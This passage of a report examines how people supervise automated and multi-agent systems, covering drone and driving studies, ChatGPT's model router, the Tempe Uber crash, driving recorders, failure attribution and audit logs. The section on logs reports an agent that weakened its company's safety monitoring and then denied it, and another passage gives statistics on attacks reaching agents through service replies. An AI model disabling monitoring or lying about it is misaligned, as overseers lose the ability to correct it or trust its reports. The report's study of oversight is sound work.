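|---|---|---|
| Workload | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Situation awareness (maximum 46) | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Trust (maximum 5) | 4.55 | 4.33 |
| Pilots who acted when one drone's battery drained too fast | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
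| Pilots who acted when visibility fell | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The last two rows tell a different story. In the battery scenario, eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time:

2 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.008.

The assistant therefore probably helped pilots notice and deal with the problem, even though they did not rate themselves as more aware. Their ratings may be a poor measure of awareness, since people who miss an event don't know they missed it.

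However, the pilots may have acted without understanding the recommendation, because the assistant selected the recommended play in advance and they could carry it out with little thought. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommendation in both scenarios, but the trial included no bad recommendations, so it did not test whether pilots would notice one.

Dulchinos and colleagues also could not tell whether pilots' trust ratings referred to the assistant or the whole ground station, a problem that matters for any system with several parts. In the debriefing, eight pilots said they liked having the assistant's messages in a separate chat from those of their human colleagues. They evidently wanted to know whether a message came from software or a person. This is a simple form of component identity, and it took them almost no effort to read.

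### Drivers and silent failures

An automated system can also fail without any alert or change of mode. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a permanent display helps in such cases. In a simulator, 48 drivers supervised a Level 2 car that failed six times to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car never issued a takeover request.

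The researchers divided the drivers into four groups. One had no added display. On the windscreen, the second group saw boxes around the objects that the car had detected, the third saw the path that the car planned to take, and the fourth saw both. The boxes showed the output of the car's perception software and the path showed that of its planner, so drivers could see what two components were doing without learning their names. When the car missed a pedestrian, the box would be missing or the path would run through the person.

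Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness higher than drivers who saw no display or both the boxes and the planned path. Adding the path seems to have reduced the benefit of showing what the car had perceived. Yet the combined display raised trust the most, by about 21 points on a scale where the average rating was 46. Raising trust without a matching gain in awareness is risky in a car that keeps missing hazards.

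Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on their success. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by raising awareness, which led to more successful takeovers. Their statistical model supports this, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well feel more aware than someone who has just hit one. With only 12 drivers per display, the study also had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

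### ChatGPT's model router

ChatGPT is a much larger case of hiding components. Until August 2025, its users could choose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI then introduced GPT-5, with a router that sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering. A single model writes each answer, so the router does not combine results as an orchestrator does.

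OpenAI wanted to spare people from choosing a model. Many had never used the reasoning models, and chief executive Sam Altman said that the share of free users who used them each day rose from under 1% to 7% after the change. An advantage of hiding components is that people could get the better model for a hard question even if they would never have picked it themselves.

Many users were angry anyway. Some missed GPT-4o, which had disappeared from the menu. Others thought the answers had got worse. Altman acknowledged that the router had been down for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Users could not see that the router was at fault, so it was natural for them to blame GPT-5 as a whole. Within about a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Altman also promised to make it clearer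 which model was answering.

The dispute returned in September, when people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. OpenAI had said earlier that month that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, even if the user had picked another, because it expected better answers for people in distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the company was testing this system, that it switched models one message at a time, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. However, users who had just selected GPT-4o had little reason to ask.

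In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching to reasoning models for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. These users got the fast model by default and could select the slower one themselves. This removed much of the automatic choice that the router was meant to give them.

The episode shows that people can notice a hidden switch and resent it, and that a fault in one hidden part can damage the reputation of the whole system. It is much weaker evidence about trained operators. ChatGPT's users had no training in what each model does well, and they could usually reread an answer or ask again. A pilot may have only seconds, but can learn beforehand what each component's name implies. The users who complained were also not a random sample, and many wanted a particular model back more than they wanted a label. To find out whether labels improve decisions even for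 ChatGPT's users, OpenAI would have to show labels to a random half of them and compare how many wrong answers each half caught.

### Permanent, on request or at a switch

A display can name the acting component all the time, only when the operator asks, or only when control passes from one component to another. None of these experiments compared the three directly, but they suggest where each is likely to fail.

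| Display | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Is there even when a failure triggers no alert | Operators may stop looking at it |
| On request | Takes no attention until the operator asks | Operators who suspect nothing do not ask |
| At a switch | Draws attention to a change | Several switches can coincide, and some failures involve no switch |

Operators can overlook a permanent display. In the NASA trial, the ground station gave pilots the battery data in both conditions, but most of them missed the problem without the assistant's messages. A display that appeared only when control switched between components would have stayed blank during the silent failures in the driving study, because the same software was driving before and after each failure.

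Giving information only on request works better for explanations than for warnings, but several of NASA's pilots wanted the assistant's reasons without having to type "why". Letting people choose how much information they see may not help much either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but were no more accurate when they chose the level of transparency than when it was fixed.

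Announcing every switch would soon burden the operator. In the example of twelve aircraft, where each aircraft's acting component changes every two minutes, reading the announcements takes 30% of the operator's time. If only one switch in ten changes what the operator has to do, announcing just those would take 3%, and a small permanent label could show the rest. But the designers would have to predict which switches matter, and if they failed to announce one that did, the operator would have only the label, which they may not look at.

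### How many agents one person can supervise

Barnes and colleagues describe two measures that researchers use to estimate how many agents one person can handle. Neglect time, N, is how long an agent can safely go without attention, and interaction time, I, is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If the agents take turns perfectly, the largest number that one person can supervise is

(N + I) / I.

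If each agent can work unattended for 90 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 10 seconds of attention (its interaction time), one operator can manage ten agents. If reading a component label adds 3 seconds to each interaction, the operator can manage only seven. But if the label also saves 5 seconds of working out what happened, interaction time falls to 8 seconds and the operator can manage twelve. A label can therefore increase or reduce an operator's workload, depending on whether it saves more time than it takes to read.

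Real agents do not take turns. If each of ten agents needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at a given moment is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26.

The problem is worse in combat, where one event can affect many agents at once. Barnes and colleagues consider these measures useful only when the demands on the operator are predictable, which is rare in combat.

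Language-model agents add more difficulties. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing test methods can support the promises of human oversight made for such systems. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents and found that these practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken, including the assumption that a human operator can effectively control the system.

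Richard and colleagues set no maximum number of agents per person. They say that oversight gets worse when one person monitors several agents under time pressure, but they leave the assessment of supervision to future work. That assessment would require experiments with human operators and a system that behaves consistently enough for them to learn how far to rely on it. An agent that remembers earlier missions may behave differently from one week to the next without any update, so a limit measured one week might not hold the next.

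Richard and colleagues use the example of a system that reassigns military units to show why the number of agents can be a poor guide to how much each officer has to check. That depends on how fast the system produces recommendations, regardless of how many officers are on duty. Officers may approve almost everything because the system is reliable or because they have stopped checking, and the approval rate doesn't show which. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend recording when officers reject a recommendation, and why.

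In another of their examples, an orchestrator has three subagents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, then combines the results. The commander receives a single plan from a single system. Each part may be sound in isolation, but the parts may assume different positions for the same forces or different timetables. Labels showing which subagent wrote each part would be accurate but would not reveal the conflict. Someone would have to compare the assumptions behind all three parts to find it, which staff officers used to do when they coordinated their plans.

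## Who answers for an action when its source is unclear?

When an automated system does harm, blame often falls on the person closest to the controls, even if several components and organisations shared control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

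The idea combines a factual claim, that the operator had little control, with a claim about fairness, that the operator gets more blame than that control justifies. An operator can be careless and still carry blame that belongs partly to others. The 737 MAX crews, for example, made mistakes, but the aircraft's design relied on them to stop MCAS. Judging how well a case fits requires knowing who and what could have prevented the harm. The crash of the Uber test car in Tempe is a good test because investigators reconstructed it to a fraction of a second.

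### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the system and take over if it made a mistake.

Volvo's own emergency braking, Uber's system and Vasquez could each have stopped or slowed the car. Volvo's braking was off, because Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their own system was driving. The NTSB's final report (2019) gives this sequence for the other two:

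| Time before impact | Uber's system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculates that a crash is imminent and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and begins to slow down | Is looking at the road |
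| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Takes the steering wheel |

Between the second and third rows, the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never detected that she was crossing the road.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the danger and the driver time to act. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

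The delay had a cost even if the crash was by then unavoidable. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second (43 miles per hour) and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, its speed on reaching her would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or 18 miles per hour, instead of the actual 39. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the true figure would have been somewhat higher. Volvo ran its own simulations of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

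Uber required safety drivers to watch the road, take over in an emergency and stay off their phones. During the drive, Vasquez's only warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away. She needed to know that Uber's system was having trouble with something ahead, but it was not designed to alert her to that. A label naming the system as the driver would not have helped, because she already knew it was driving.

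The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by Vasquez failing to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive driver, it found, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, which led to weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and too little protection against the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

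In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had a clear duty and the means to carry it out, so some of the blame was fair. But prosecutors charged nobody else, although other people had made the crash more likely or more severe by switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, adding the delay and leaving one person to watch alone. Her mistake was also far easier to prove, because a camera inside the car had filmed it.

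### Interfaces and the tracing condition

Rules can reduce this unfairness by requiring that operators get what they need to do their job. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

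These provisions do not require a display to name the acting component. On an aircraft with interchangeable autonomy software, a status line reading "mission autonomy on" could arguably comply without showing whose program was running. The requirement about switching functions on and off may do more for fairness, because it is hard to justify holding operators responsible for a function they cannot stop.

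Theories of meaningful human control require more than a good interface. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two conditions on which much of this work rests. Under the tracking condition, a system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people. Under the tracing condition, responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one person. A more practical version of the tracing condition requires each action of the automation to be linked to someone who is aware of being responsible for it.

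That person could be a designer, a manager or a commander, and need not be steering or even present. The requirement is therefore looser than that of Hepworth and colleagues, who take meaningful human control to require direct oversight. It also doesn't depend on the operator knowing which component is acting.

The system in the Tempe crash may have fallen short of the stricter versions of the theory, in which tracing requires one person to have both the knowledge and the responsibility. Vasquez knew that she was responsible for watching the road, but may not have known how little the car would do in an emergency. The engineers who built in the delay knew this, but none of them was responsible for watching that road. Uber could have met the requirement by telling its safety drivers exactly when the car would not brake.

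### Blended steering and switched control

Tracing an action to its source is harder when a person and a machine steer together. George and colleagues had 24 people drive a simulated car along a two-lane road at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour, overtaking slower traffic. In four runs, the driver and the software applied force to the wheel at the same time. In four others, the software steered until the driver pushed on the wheel, then gave up all control and gradually took it back once the driver had eased off for a second. In each of these runs, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash.

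With blended steering, drivers responded sooner, needed less force and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. The researchers detected a driver's response differently in the two modes, which could account for part of the gap in reaction times but not for the larger safety margin.

Drivers also rated blended steering higher for having enough control. This comparison was exploratory. The researchers had made no prediction about it and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so a larger study would have to confirm it.

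The evidence on responsibility was mixed. One participant felt responsible in both modes, as a driver when the steering was blended and as a supervisor when control switched. Another felt less responsible under switched control because their hands were idle. A third felt less responsible under blended steering because the wheel had forced them into some moves. Neither how often drivers intervened nor how far they departed from the software's path predicted how responsible they felt.

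Some of the results suggest that feeling in control is a poor guide to being in control. Drivers who reacted later to the failure tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This could be a chance finding. The researchers tested 15 such relationships, and if none of them were real, the chance of at least one result this strong (p = 0.014) would be about

1 − 0.986¹⁵ ≈ 0.19,

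assuming that the tests were independent. A firmer result is that drivers felt the car understood them better when it pushed against them less. The software was following a path recorded in advance and could not understand anyone.

A driver can be sincerely wrong about how much control they had, so courts and investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on the driver's impression.

### What a driving recorder stores

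Such evidence can come from a recorder in the car. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. An ordinary event data recorder stores physical measurements, such as speed and braking, for a few seconds around a crash. The DSSAD stores changes in who is driving, over months of use. Its entries include:

- when the system switched on or off, and whether the driver ended it with a button, the steering wheel or a pedal;
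- each request for the driver to take over, and the reason for it;
- emergency manoeuvres, and manoeuvres that bring the car to a safe stop when the driver does not respond;
- serious failures and detected collisions.

Each entry has a timestamp, and the record includes the software version. The record must have room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of driving. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules that extend a similar requirement to automated driving systems in general.

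Records from a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) would be useful to a prosecutor or an insurer, but the UN negotiators who worked on the system said that liability was not its main purpose. UN vehicle regulations set the conditions for approving a vehicle, while each country's law determines who pays or goes to prison. A record showing that the automated system was on and had not asked the driver to take over could therefore clear a driver in one country but not in another.

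In Tempe, a DSSAD would have settled very little. It would have shown that Uber's system was driving until Vasquez took the wheel and that it had not asked her to take over earlier, which nobody disputed. It would not have shown the misclassifications, the one-second delay or that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was disabled. Regulation No. 157 also allows an error of one second in the recorded times, and nearly all the relevant interaction between the system and the driver happened in the last 1.2 seconds. The NTSB needed Uber's own engineering data to reconstruct what happened.

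The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) treats the automation as a single driver, which is suitable for determining whether the person or the car was in charge. Finding the faulty component within the automation requires a record of what each component received and did.

### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Systems of language-model agents often leave a written record because the agents exchange messages. When a task fails, developers can have another language model read the transcript and identify the agent at fault. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

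The main test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. When it appeared, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Random guessing would score about 24% and 14%, based on the baselines that *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports for the two halves of the benchmark. The early methods therefore helped somewhat in finding the agent but were almost no help in finding the step.

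Later methods do better mainly by working out how information moved between agents. Liao and colleagues start at the final failure and trace back the information that contributed to it, and they look separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also works backwards from the result, and gives the model full details of only the steps that contributed to it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which earlier steps each step used, marks the suspicious steps and follows their effects forward.

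| Method | Model reading the transcript | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 24% | 14% |
| Best methods in 2025 | Various | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The conditions differed. For example, Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, while Liao and colleagues did not. Even so, the improvement since 2025 is large, especially for steps.

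Even the best of these methods names the wrong agent for more than a quarter of failures. This accuracy is enough to help with debugging, where a wrong guess wastes some of a developer's time, but not for a company to decide which agent's supplier to hold responsible.

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because an agent can pass on a mistake it did not make. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. One agent ran code that correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. Another misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. A label on that answer would name the agent that wrote it, and a trace of its sources would lead back to the correct code, but the error occurred between those two points, when one agent used another's result.

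Guo and colleagues therefore check each important handoff to see whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully. In their experiments, using only the dependencies between steps gave mixed results. Adding the handoff checks raised step-level accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four sets of runs they examined.

Longer transcripts are much harder. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps, compared with an average of fewer than 9 in the larger half of Who&When. The best method found the exact step 23.6% of the time. Only 36% of its guesses were within five steps of the right one, so a person using them to check the log would often look in the wrong place.

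### Planted errors and natural ones

Scores are much higher when researchers planted the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replayed successful runs up to a chosen point and then injected a mistake, producing 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. This removes any doubt about the right answer, an advantage over expert judgement.

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to pick out the step that went wrong. It found the exact step in 90.86% of the planted failures they used, but its accuracy on two collections of natural failures was 27.06% and 37.46%.

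Longer runs and fewer training examples may explain some of that difference, but planted errors may also leave traces that natural ones do not. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in the planted failures, the program still found the right step 86.75% of the time. Without those words, it could hardly have judged whether a claim was true, so it was probably responding to the form of the text.

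The program also did badly on agent systems it had not seen in training. It was right 49.0% of the time, while always naming the last step was right 49.4% of the time. An investigator would often face a new system with no labelled failures, so a score on planted errors is a poor guide to how far a court or regulator could rely on the method.

### How the measure changes who gets the credit

Developers can also change an agent and run the system again. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, show that the answer then depends on which change they make. They write an agent's score as

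φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here S is a set of other agents that the researchers have already changed, v(S) is how well the system performs after those changes, and w(S) is the weight given to S. The term in brackets is the extra effect of changing agent i.

Changing an agent can mean removing it, giving it a different language model or rewriting its instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system succeeds on 80% of tasks. It can't run without its orchestrator, and without its research agent it succeeds on 60%. Removal therefore makes the orchestrator look four times as important, because success falls by 80 points rather than 20. Now suppose that a weaker model in the orchestrator lowers success to 78%, while the same model in the research agent lowers it to 55%. The research agent now looks far more important, because success falls by 25 points rather than 2.

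Lu and colleagues found this kind of shift on PlanCraft, a planning test set in the game Minecraft. They measured how evenly importance was spread among agents, from 0 (one agent had all of it) to 1 (all agents had equal shares). In systems where an orchestrator directs the other agents, the figure was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the agents' models. Removing agents mostly shows which ones the system cannot run without, and those are not necessarily the ones that do their work badly.

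The division of blame also depends on how each agent's contribution is measured. The method that takes the least computation, leave-one-out, changes one agent at a time. Lu and colleagues found that it identified the most important agents about as well as methods that try many combinations, with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. But it is poorly suited to assigning blame when agents duplicate each other's work. Suppose that two agents both check a route for no-fly zones, and that the system succeeds 80% of the time if at least one check is in place and never if neither is. Removing one agent changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing each agent over every possible order of removal, assigns each a loss of 40 percentage points. If both checks failed and an aircraft entered a no-fly zone, an investigator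 relying on leave-one-out would blame neither agent.

Running a system repeatedly takes a lot of computation, so some researchers use a language model to predict the result of removing an agent. On PlanCraft, this used about a fifth as much text as real removal, but the prediction was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, depending on the set-up. In most of these errors, the model predicted success where the system failed. Using a more capable model did not help.

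The ranking also depends on which outcome people measure. In a medical system that Lu and colleagues audited, some agents improved the diagnosis but made the system's behaviour less ethical. A hospital that kept agents for their accuracy could therefore keep some that lead to complaints.

All these scores are averages over many tasks. A developer can use them to decide which agent to improve, but an agent that is usually the weakest may not have contributed to a particular failure.

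### What a log has to hold

For a particular failure, investigators depend on what the system recorded. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five things that a record must support:

| Requirement | What the record must make possible | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Reconstructing what each action was | The log shows a database query but not what the agent asked for |
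| Lifecycle coverage | Seeing the context, including retries and approvals | The log shows an email but not that a rule had blocked the first version |
| Policy checkability | Deciding whether the action broke a rule | The rule requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Following the chain back to whoever started it | The log names the last agent but not the one that delegated the task |
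| Evidence integrity | Trusting that nobody has altered the record | Anyone with access can edit the entries |

Their example of a broken chain resembles the unexplained left turn. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows only that B made the call. An investigator who relied only on the log would blame B, much as an operator who sees "Return" on the screen may blame the autopilot for carrying out another component's request.

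An action is harder to trace when it passes through more handoffs. If a system has a 95% chance of recording each handoff, independently of the others, it has a 0.95⁴, or about 81%, chance of recording all four between a user, an agent, an add-on, a tool and an outside service.

A missing field in a log can do more damage than a missing entry because it affects every entry. If a rule says that a person must approve every payment and the log has no place to record approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether any payment complied. Nian and colleagues give such payments a third verdict, separate from "complied" and "violated", which is fairer than assuming that the operator broke the rule or that the system followed it.

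Better records need not slow a system down much. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Later changes to a tamper-evident entry can be detected, but the entry may have been false when the system wrote it, so a log should record actions directly instead of relying on an agent's description. Such descriptions can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

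Even a complete log covers only the systems its owner controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the first case, that organisation can require every component to keep the same kind of record. In the second, the organisations have to agree on this beforehand. In the third, an investigator may find that half the chain is in the logs of a company with no duty to hand them over.

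### What a log can settle

A good log can show which component issued a command, when, what information it had and whether a person overrode it. For the unexplained left turn, it could show which of the five sources turned the aircraft. If it also stored the display, it could show whether the operator had any way of knowing the source at the time. This matters most for the operator's share of the blame, but engineers can easily leave it out of a log designed to find software faults.

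Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely happened at the same time. To show that an agent failed because of a false message, someone has to restore the system to the moment before the agent acted, change only the message and let the system continue.

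Counting only successful attacks can mislead. In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through replies from online services, but 84.6% of all the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that those replies are especially dangerous. Accident reports can mislead in the same way when nobody counts the flights that landed safely.

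Rerunning the system can also mislead, because the restored copy may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated system at 24 points. Copies restored from the same point always agreed with one another, but they did not always match the original run. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies departed from the original at 9 of the 24 points, and at a 20% failure rate they departed at 20 points. The saved state had left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original.

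The final score was the same in every case, so the differences would not always matter. The test also used a fixed script instead of a language model, whose answers can vary for the same input. An investigator should therefore check that a restored system reproduces the original failure before changing anything, and should repeat the run enough times to see how much it varies by chance.

Logs do not record what a person understood. In Tempe, records showed that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another device. Either way she was not watching the road, but her lawyers' account would put more of the blame on her employer.

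A log also cannot establish who should answer for an action. It can show that a driver looked away for five seconds, a program delayed braking for one, and a company put one person in the car instead of two. How much blame each deserves depends on their duties, and organisations can settle much of that before anything goes wrong. If Uber had named a person responsible for the decision to delay braking, the timeline would have led investigators to that person as directly as the camera footage led them to Vasquez.
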